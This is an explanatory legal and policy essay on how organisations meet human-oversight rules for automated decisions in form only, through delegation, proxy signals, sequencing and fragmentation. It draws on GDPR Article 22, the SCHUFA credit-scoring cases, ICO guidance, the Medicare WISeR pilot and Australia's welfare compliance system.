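# How human oversight of automated decisions is bypassed through delegation, proxies and splitting, and how to prevent it

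## What human oversight rules require and how they can be met in form only

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or helps to decide, how an organisation treats a person. Banks use such systems to accept or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, public bodies to calculate benefits and insurers to set premiums. Many laws impose a human oversight requirement on these systems, which means that a person must take part in the decision, supervise the system, or review the outcome on request. The reviewer is the person whose involvement is meant to satisfy that requirement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that French law barred courts as early as 1978 from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and that an EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right.

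In a recent case, the ride-hailing company Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were off. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the joint board of the EU's data protection authorities. The Dutch authority concluded that Uber had made these decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated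 driver suspensions* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that the company ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human reviews.

According to the authority's findings, no human reviewed the software's decision before it affected the driver. Cases are harder when a company has an employee confirm each suspension. Whether that employee makes any legal difference depends on the kind of rule in force. Some rules limit the decisions that software may make alone. Others require an organisation to have someone supervise a system while it runs, usually without requiring that person to look at every case. A third kind gives the affected person a right to have a human review the outcome afterwards. A single law can combine several of these kinds of rule, as the best-known law does.

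### Limits on decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It binds the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. It applies only when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's recitals give two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

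Article 22 has three exceptions. A controller may leave a decision to software when this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. A solely automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

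In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, treated Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the controller whether or not anyone objects. It rejected the reading that the article protects only people who invoke it, which was arguable because the article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Dutch authority applied the article to Uber in the same way as the Working Party.

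Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the prohibition and its safeguards no longer apply, including the customer's right to ask for a human review afterwards. A bank can therefore tell a loan applicant whose file appeared on an employee's screen that the article does not apply because a human has already been involved. The Working Party wrote that the involvement must be more than token, so a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not take the decision outside the article. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London's public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review as the test of whether a decision is solely automated and human review as a duty in its own right. It notes that many decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to review and transparency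 duties under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus proposal, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025, would have rewritten the article as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would have applied even where a human could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also seem to have been unconvinced. EDRi's later commentary, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft of their first compromise text no longer included the change to Article 22. The proposal was on its way to the European Parliament in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU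 Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In late August the EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, still listed Parliament's position as outstanding and the existing rules as fully in force. Article 22 therefore keeps its original wording for now. If the Council's final position left the amendment out, only Parliament or the negotiations between the institutions could bring it back.

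The United Kingdom, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposed. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Article 22B restricts solely automated significant decisions in two situations. If the decision uses sensitive data, the controller needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with substantial public interest. If the controller processes the data on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes the law approves in advance, it may not fully automate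 the decision. In all other cases, software may decide alone on any lawful basis, provided the controller supplies the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

This changes what a British organisation gains from a reviewer in name only. Such a reviewer appears to lift a ban under the EU rule, but the UK rule usually imposes no ban, so the organisation mainly avoids having to explain decisions and handle challenges. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that in certain described cases there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. This power creates uncertainty because a minister could use it to rule out a common form of token review or to approve one.

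The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never did. Under Article 22A, the officer would have to be meaningfully involved in taking the decision.

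### Duties to supervise a system in use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses oversight by regulating AI systems as products. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits, and life and health insurance. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

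Article 14, as adopted, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they should enable the people in charge to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. To the same extent, they should enable those people to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,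 authority and support.

These duties specify what a human overseer needs in more detail than Article 22 does. They are looser on one point, because neither of the articles that impose them generally requires the overseer to examine an individual decision before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. A deployer could therefore appoint a trained employee who has a working override button but only watches aggregate figures on a dashboard and never opens a case. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how authorities and courts interpret "effectively", which they have not yet had occasion to do.

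The EU institutions have also moved to postpone these duties, which were originally due to apply in August 2026. By March, the Council and Parliament had each adopted a position on extending the deadline, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). To act before August, they handled the extension separately from the proposals on the GDPR, including the one on Article 22. Until the high-risk duties apply, Europeans who are denied a loan or a job interview by software must rely mainly on data protection law for human oversight.

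### What regulators count as meaningful review

All these rules depend on some idea of what a reviewer must be able to do. Meaningful review, in the sense used from here on, is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, who actually uses them. The fullest official attempt to spell out such a standard comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM being automated decision-making), the regulator expects the human involved in a decision to:

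- look at it early enough for the review to make a difference;
- be able to influence the result;
- hold the authority, and the freedom of judgement, to change what the system decided;
- know enough, through training and qualifications, to follow the system's logic and output and to recognise its limits and risks;
- weigh the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases receive no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because the designer finished work before the person's case arose. An employee who only enters the data also leaves the decision to the software. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

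The ICO also says that human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. The companion chapter, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes this from human intervention, which is the review a person can request after a solely automated decision. The later reviewer needs much the same authority and training as the earlier one, and access to all the relevant data, the original facts and any new evidence the person supplies. The organisation must respond within one month, or within three if the request is complex, so someone whose bank account is frozen by a solely automated decision could wait up to three months for a response.

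The ICO's draft criteria don't cover how many minutes a reviewer has for each case. LOTI wants review to be "timely", which concerns when it happens. The ICO's list is not exhaustive, so the regulator could take workload into account, but it gives organisations no figure to plan against. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement, which seems right if the manager weighs the case. However, a manager who issued forty warnings in ten minutes from the same list would leave nearly the same record.

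The ICO's published documents suggest that the draft is not yet final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and in July its *Technology* page still listed the update as being drafted, with the final version due in "Winter 2026". ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, refers to the regulator's "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions but does not name the March draft. The previous guidance remains available, as ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains, and the new text will feed into a statutory code of practice. That code was still to come on 9 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). British organisations therefore have only a provisional account of how the ICO will apply the statutory test of meaningful involvement, which is already in force.

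### Bypass and its four forms

A bypass is an arrangement that satisfies the wording of an oversight requirement while the reviewer has little or no influence on outcomes. The definition is based on influence because agreement with the system does not by itself show whether a reviewer is checking its decisions. If a system errs in five cases out of a hundred, a careful reviewer will confirm the ninety-five correct decisions and change the other five, while a reviewer who reads nothing will confirm all hundred. A job title, training certificate or override button may make it possible for a reviewer to correct errors, but does not show that the reviewer does so.

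The definition covers both deliberate and unintended cases. Some organisations deliberately avoid a rule, for instance by adding a signature so that a lawyer can argue the decision was not "solely" automated. Others stop meaningful review gradually, without planning to. In a hypothetical benefits office, each officer checks ten recommendations a day with the file open. Claims rise, posts stay vacant and the software is usually right, so two years later each officer confirms sixty a day from a summary screen. Nobody in the office chose to end human review, and the written procedure has not changed.

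The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that oversight in form only is common enough to worry a regulator. After speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, but the evidence often pointed to no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*. Thirty employers are too few to show how widespread the practice is, and the ICO called it only "likely". The finding does show that an organisation can misjudge its own process, in which case penalties for deliberate evasion will do little unless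 someone also measures what the reviewers change.

Bypassing human oversight affects a rejected job applicant the same way whether the employer planned it or let it happen gradually. In both cases, the bypass usually takes one of four forms, which often occur together.

Delegation passes the decision or its review to another organisation, person or program. For example, a bank may follow a score that a credit bureau computed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR covers this arrangement.

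An organisation uses a proxy signal when it substitutes something measurable for the decision or the human judgement. It may call a score advice when the score in effect makes the decision, or offer a click, a signature or the time spent on review as proof that someone thought about the case. Reliance thresholds, such as the "substantial factor" test in some US laws, give organisations a reason to call a score advice, because the rule applies only when the decision depends on the software to a certain degree.

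Sequencing puts the human step after the outcome is fixed or has taken effect, or where it never covers the people harmed. For example, a recruiter may carefully read every shortlisted application after software has rejected nine in ten candidates.

Fragmentation splits one decision into parts, each of which falls outside the oversight requirement. Article 6(3) of the AI Act, for example, exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and several such tasks in a row can decide a case.

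Any oversight rule with a boundary has to define who decides, what counts as human involvement, when it must occur and what makes up a single decision. An organisation can rearrange its process to get around each definition without changing the results. Delegation changes who appears to decide, a proxy signal changes what passes for involvement, sequencing changes when involvement occurs, and fragmentation changes what counts as one decision. Organisations also have a financial incentive to do this, since meaningful review takes paid hours on every case, whereas redrawing a workflow is mostly a single expense. Drift can occur without any redesign if the budget fails to grow with the caseload.

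Legislators cannot solve this problem by removing the limits on which automated decisions a rule covers. A rule that covered every automatic outcome would apply to a business whose payment system accepts some cards and rejects others. The ICO gives this as an example of a human making the decision in advance and the software merely applying it.

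## Decisions made through another organisation's score

A bank that does not want to make automated decisions can buy the automated part from another company. The scoring company collects data about a loan applicant, computes a score that predicts whether they will repay, and sends it to the bank. It says that it has only supplied information. The bank refuses the loan because the score is low, and says that an employee, or its own lending policy, made the decision. If the applicant asks why the score is low or wants a person to reconsider it, the scoring company refers them to the bank, which has only the score. On a narrow reading, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the applicant no rights against either company, because one company does the automated scoring and another makes the decision.

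Banks bought credit scores for decades before Article 22 existed, so this form of delegation often bypasses human oversight unintentionally. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Its scores matter well beyond loans because Germans regularly undergo credit checks when they open a current account or take out a mobile phone contract, as the consumer federation vzbv (2026) points out.

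### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank described as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her, according to PPC Land. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the EU Court of Justice's judgment in her case, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

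Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether computing a score could itself be an automated decision. According to Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan, and companies had until then understood that a final human step of this kind kept Article 22 from applying. The CJEU did not discuss the employee in its reasoning.

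The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, taking the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The GDPR does not define a "decision", but under its recitals a decision "may include a measure". The court therefore held that the term is broad enough to include a computed probability of repayment.

The Court applied the "solely" condition to the production of the score, which was automated, not to the bank's use of it, so the involvement of a bank employee could not affect whether the condition was met.

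The CJEU considered the bank's conduct only when assessing whether the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", and had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. The CJEU held that, on those facts, the score plays a determining role in granting credit and so significantly affects the applicant. If a third party draws strongly on a score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with someone, the agency that computes the score is itself taking an automated decision about that person.

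The Court supported this reading by arguing that, with three parties involved, treating the score as merely preparatory would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in protection. The agency would escape the article's conditions even though its automated output largely settled the matter. The applicant could not ask the agency for the logic behind the decision, because the agency would not have made one. The bank could not supply it either, even if its refusal also counted as an automated decision, because a bank generally does not have that information.

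An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions to the prohibition. The contract exception fits poorly because the agency has no contract with the applicant. *SCHUFA case*, a commentary by the law firm TLT, points out that the English text of the GDPR allows decisions necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could include the bank, while the German text has "the controller", which suggests the scorer. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a German court has since ruled out the exception because the person had no contract with SCHUFA. Consent is also doubtful, because people who need a loan are hardly free to refuse it. The remaining exception is authorisation by national law. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the only candidate, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection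 Act, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German courts.

### A test that depends on the client

The judgment prevents the simplest version of the bypass, in which the scorer avoids responsibility by saying that the bank decides. But the scorer's duties now depend on how its client uses the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another bank weighs it among several. The GDPR requires people to be informed before the processing begins, so the scorer would have to know in advance how each client will use the score. Employers and insurers also use such scores, and the scorer cannot foresee every use.

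The Court also gave no figure for "draws strongly". Its finding about "almost all cases" described the facts before it and did not set a minimum. A refusal rate alone is weak evidence that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores may also have low incomes or large debts, and a bank that never looked at the score might refuse many of the same people. The Wiesbaden court's observation is stronger evidence. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court observed that a deficient score almost always led to refusal even where the investment otherwise appeared worthwhile.

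Scorers can respond by changing their contracts. TLT expected credit agencies to seek assurances from lenders that they do not draw strongly on scores. The lawyers Lölfing and Boardman write in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, in their experience, agencies' contracts typically already require lenders to consider other factors and not to base a decision solely on the score. The two lawyers conclude that the CJEU started from a questionable premise. SCHUFA told the Bayreuth court that its contracts barred clients from further automated processing of the score.

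An assurance of this kind shows only what the lender promised. A bank can sign one and still refuse everyone below a cut-off, with an employee confirming each refusal. The agency gains a document it can show to a court, and has a reason not to ask whether the bank keeps its promise. Lenders have a similar incentive to rely on paperwork. PayTechLaw warns them that using the score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22, and says that a lender wishing to avoid this must demonstrate a holistic assessment, which may include documented human involvement. If a lender adds the documentation without actually weighing income, debts and collateral, it has only replaced delegation with a proxy signal.

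### German courts and legislators since 2023

Because the test depends on facts inside the bank, German litigation has mostly been about who must prove them. Several regional courts made the proof easy for consumers. According to PayTechLaw, the court in Leipzig held in 2024 that an abstract risk of the score having a determining influence was enough. The court in Bamberg inferred the score's influence from its commercial use and from letters by banks. It prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score solely by automated means and awarded €1,000 in damages.

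The Bayreuth case shows most fully how such proof works. The claimant had applied to one bank after another for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and was always refused. LG Bayreuth reasoned that companies which pay for SCHUFA's scores presumably rely on them, and left it to SCHUFA to rebut this. It added that a lender in largely automated mass business would be very unlikely to review a refusal individually after a bad score. For larger loans, the court considered that even a good score was probably only one criterion among several. The claimant still had to show that a client of SCHUFA had refused her a specific contract, and the judges went through the list of inquiries with her one by one. SCHUFA offered no evidence that its clients decided on another basis. The court awarded her €3,000 but dismissed her request for a general order against fully automated scoring, because the lawfulness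 of a score depends on the individual case.

The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich were stricter and demanded specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. OLG München (2025) also found no basis in the GDPR for a general ban on scoring. Both courts pointed out that consumer credit law obliges lenders to consider income and assets as well, but this duty does not show that a bank gives income any weight once the score is low. PayTechLaw notes that the consumer credit provisions leave lenders discretion, and that their effect is especially contentious for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

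In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court decided the original case in the applicant's favour. TeamBank had said that it queried SCHUFA for every application but treated the score as one factor among many. The court still held that TeamBank relied on the score sufficiently, according to PPC Land. On this approach, a lender can draw strongly on a score while also considering other factors. TeamBank used a scorecard made for its own loan product, which drew on TeamBank's record of defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. Lenders have a scorecard built when the standard one predicts too poorly for their customers, so they are likely to give its results heavy weight. The court ordered Hesse's commissioner, who had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, to take action against SCHUFA but let him choose the measure, as IHK Saarland reports. It also allowed an appeal.

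Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, that consumers must still prove that a contract decision depended heavily on the score. To do so, they need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision followed soon afterwards, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026). Courts then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled partly for the four claimants without establishing enough about how the scores affected particular contracts, so the Federal Court sent the cases back.

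A lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb told the Berliner Morgenpost, in *Schufa*, that the ruling gave consumers no reason to celebrate, because people must now show a significant impairment before they can enforce their right to information. The complaint is fair for someone who wants to check a score before applying for anything. But someone a lender has already refused benefits from the presumption, because they no longer need to prove what happened inside the bank. How much this helps will depend on what courts accept as a rebuttal. The presumption would do little if a clause in SCHUFA's contracts were enough, but SCHUFA lost in Bayreuth despite that clause.

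Legislators have moved more slowly. A first bill would have added a section 37a on scoring to the Federal Data Protection Act, but the Bundestag did not vote on it before its term ended in early 2025. According to PayTechLaw, a new proposal for that section aimed to give scoring its own legal basis, though PayTechLaw left open whether it would satisfy EU law. An amendment meant to make credit scoring more transparent takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt heute zu Transparenz beim alten Schufa-Score* (2026). A statute that authorises scoring would help agencies only if it also contained the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

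### What a refused applicant can find out

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her creditworthiness. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the Court held the main purpose of this right is to let people use their other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. The controller must describe intelligibly how it actually used the person's data. It cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets, because a court or supervisory authority must weigh the secret against the person's rights.

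An explanation of how different data would have changed the result can meet this standard, but a complicated formula does not. German courts have turned the principle into fairly concrete orders. LG Bayreuth required SCHUFA to state what the score would have been without each piece of data it had used. If several similar entries made no difference one at a time, SCHUFA had to leave them all out and report the combined effect. The Wiesbaden court asked for a ranking of the factors from most to least influential and an explanation of why 85.96% counted as a high risk. According to PPC Land, it did not require SCHUFA to reveal its formulas or comparison groups.

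One of the October 2026 cases shows why lists of values are not enough. The claimant had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him in a year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that his stated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries by the same bank, and the letter did not explain the difference. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's 2023 letters are inadequate wherever the right to an explanation exists, but left the court in Dresden to decide how much detail is required. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, and it plans to retire the old one by the end of 2028.

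*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned the scorer's explanation. A lender or phone company that holds only the score cannot explain a calculation it has never seen, but it can explain its own part in the decision. If its refusal is itself an automated decision, for instance because its software rejects everyone below a cut-off, it must itself explain the logic, including the cut-off and whatever else it considered. Sweden's data protection authority applied a similar standard in 2022 when it fined the bank Klarna for shortcomings in its privacy notice. The notice listed the kinds of data Klarna used, but Mike reports that the authority also expected it to state the circumstances that always lead to refusal.

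A refused applicant may therefore have to ask the scorer why the score was low and the client how it affected the application. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in VwGH (2026) that the right to the scorer's explanation applies only if an automated decision affecting the person actually occurred, and that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. If the client gave the score little weight, the applicant can obtain the data the scorer holds but may have no right to learn how it produced the score.

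### Dividing responsibility between scorer and user

Human review is harder to secure than an explanation. If the score is the automated decision, the applicant can ask the scorer for human intervention. When the Bayreuth court examined SCHUFA's process, people could have wrong entries corrected or deleted, but there was no procedure for having a person reconsider the score. Even with such a procedure, a SCHUFA employee could at most improve the score, because only the bank can grant the loan. The bank may argue that it owes no further review because its own employee already took part in the decision. The applicant could therefore succeed against SCHUFA without anyone reconsidering the loan application.

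One remedy is to make both organisations answer for the outcome. TLT already reads the judgment as requiring one exception for the agency and another for the lender whenever the lender relies heavily on the score. Article 26 of the GDPR is a stronger tool. It makes organisations joint controllers if they jointly determine why and how they process personal data, and a person can exercise their rights against any of them. An agency that builds a scorecard for one bank from that bank's own defaults could plausibly be a joint controller with the bank, although the Wiesbaden court's question to the CJEU described the lender as a separate controller. Joint responsibility would also give banks a reason to check the scores they buy. According to PayTechLaw, a lender with its own legal basis can normally use a score that an agency produced unlawfully, but this is harder if the lender is a joint controller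 or knows of the breach.

The two companies could also address this in their contract. The agency would send the main reasons with each low score, name someone who can recheck it, and agree to answer by a deadline. The bank would agree to reopen the application if the score changes. A loan officer who has the reasons could notice, for instance, that frequent changes of address lowered the score and that the applicant moves often for work. Without them, the officer can only accept the score or ignore it. A small lender has little power to get these terms from a dominant agency, so a legislator or regulator would probably have to require them.

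Another proposal would require scorers to monitor how clients use their scores. An agency could ask each lender for its refusal rates by score band and compare them with what the lender has promised. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off, including most of those with steady incomes and few debts. The lender's assurance that the score is only one factor would be hard to believe, and the agency would have to treat its scores for that lender as decisions. Article 72 of the AI Act comes close to such a duty. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, some of which may come from deployers. But a scorer could analyse performance, such as how well its scores predict default, without learning how much weight a lender gives the scores.

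The main objection is that these duties burden companies that do not control the final decision. A credit agency cannot observe how a bank makes its credit decisions, and its contracts may already forbid the conduct for which it would be liable. Making it monitor its customers could require lenders to hand over more personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle that organisations should process no more data than they need. Lölfing and Boardman add that the judgment is difficult to apply because it is unclear when a score is decisive.

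The objection is strongest for a small scorer whose clients pass its numbers on to others, and weaker for SCHUFA. LG Bayreuth doubted whether SCHUFA could plead ignorance of why banks had refused the claimant, since it had contracts with those banks and could easily have asked them. SCHUFA's clients also report data on their customers back to it, so in many cases it may be able to see whether a new loan followed an inquiry. Lenders can report refusal rates as totals, without names. The agency also need not be liable for the whole outcome. It controls the calculation and can explain and recheck it, while the lender decides how much weight to give the score and can reconsider the application. A rule that gave each company duties matching its own part would not require either to control the other.

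Monitoring would matter less if the duty to explain did not depend on the client. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible inspiration. That act requires agencies to disclose credit scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would also extend the EU's prohibition to scores that no client relies on. A legislator could avoid this by applying the duty to explain to all scores, but the prohibition and the right to human review only to those on which a client draws strongly. Applicants could then learn why their score was low without first having to prove how the bank used it.

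## Handing the review to contractors, junior staff or other software

An organisation that makes its own decisions can still delegate the task of reviewing them. It may hire a contractor to check the software's recommendations, assign the task to junior staff, or run a second program to check the first. Each arrangement leaves a record that a review took place. But a contractor may have too little time for each file, a junior officer may have no authority to depart from the software's recommendation, and a second program cannot use information outside its data.

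Under the GDPR, the controller remains responsible even when someone else does the reviewing. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, derive this from the accountability principle, which requires a controller to comply with the regulation and be able to prove it. They argue that adding a person to the process achieves little unless the controller also governs that person's work. They want controllers to do this mainly through data protection impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's risks, both before introducing human review and throughout the system's life. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, wants these assessments to also cover the reviewers' qualifications and performance.

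### Contractors whose pay depends on the result

A contract that pays per file rewards speed. If a contractor receives $30 per file and each reviewer costs $120 an hour, it loses money on every file that takes longer than fifteen minutes. Its reviewers may be well qualified and free to change the outcome, but they lack the time to work through a difficult case.

A contractor's pay can also depend on what it decides, as it does in a current pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, launched the six-year pilot, called WISeR, in six states on 1 January 2026. Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before treatment, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Doctors in the six states now need approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid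 injections for spinal pain and nerve stimulators for incontinence. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. A doctor may treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a share of the savings from each refusal that stands. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on the procedure in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. The company earns nothing for an approval, although it bears the cost of processing every request.

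CMS has set several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company receives at most one payment per patient for a given procedure, and none if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits the companies and can cut their pay or remove them from the pilot.

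These rules make a careless refusal expensive when the doctor persists, but much less so when the doctor or patient gives up. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors get 30 reversed, the company keeps its payment for the other 70 unless an audit finds them.

The pilot's early record is poor, though much of the evidence comes from its critics. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from January to March in which CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* (HEALTH CARE un-covered) reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan because the company had missed deadlines for reviewing requests. Doctors in the state complained of "blanket denials" and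 more paperwork, according to *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal funds on the pilot, according to *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026).

This evidence is stronger on delay than on token review. The digital rights group EFF, which sued CMS for the pilot's records, points out that little is known about the companies' AI systems and that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), EFF's account of about 1,000 pages of those records, emphasises delays, denials and reports of patient harm, none of which shows whether a clinician read a particular file.

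Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this with an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt. Both can be true, because a clinician may have decided every refusal. The software could still influence those decisions, since the clinician would know it had not approved the request. CMS could clarify this by publishing how often clinicians approve the requests that the software passes to them.

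### Staff who cannot depart from the output

WISeR's clinicians have the authority to approve a request. Officers in Australia's welfare system had similar authority by law, but they could not use it in the software they worked with. Job seekers in that system must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, they collect demerit points for unexcused failures, which can eventually lead to penalties. The third penalty cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

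Until 2022, the law required officers to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to complete these tasks without a reasonable excuse. An act passed in April of that year gave officers discretion. An officer who found no reasonable excuse still had to consider the person's circumstances and could decide not to cancel, as InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* explains. The responsible department, DEWR, had developed the new law itself but did not update the computer system to reflect it.

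The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments automatically, without anyone considering their circumstances. When an officer recorded a failure without an excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once. The department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, more than two years after Parliament passed the relevant act. Another 45 people then lost their payments under a related provision that the department had not yet paused.

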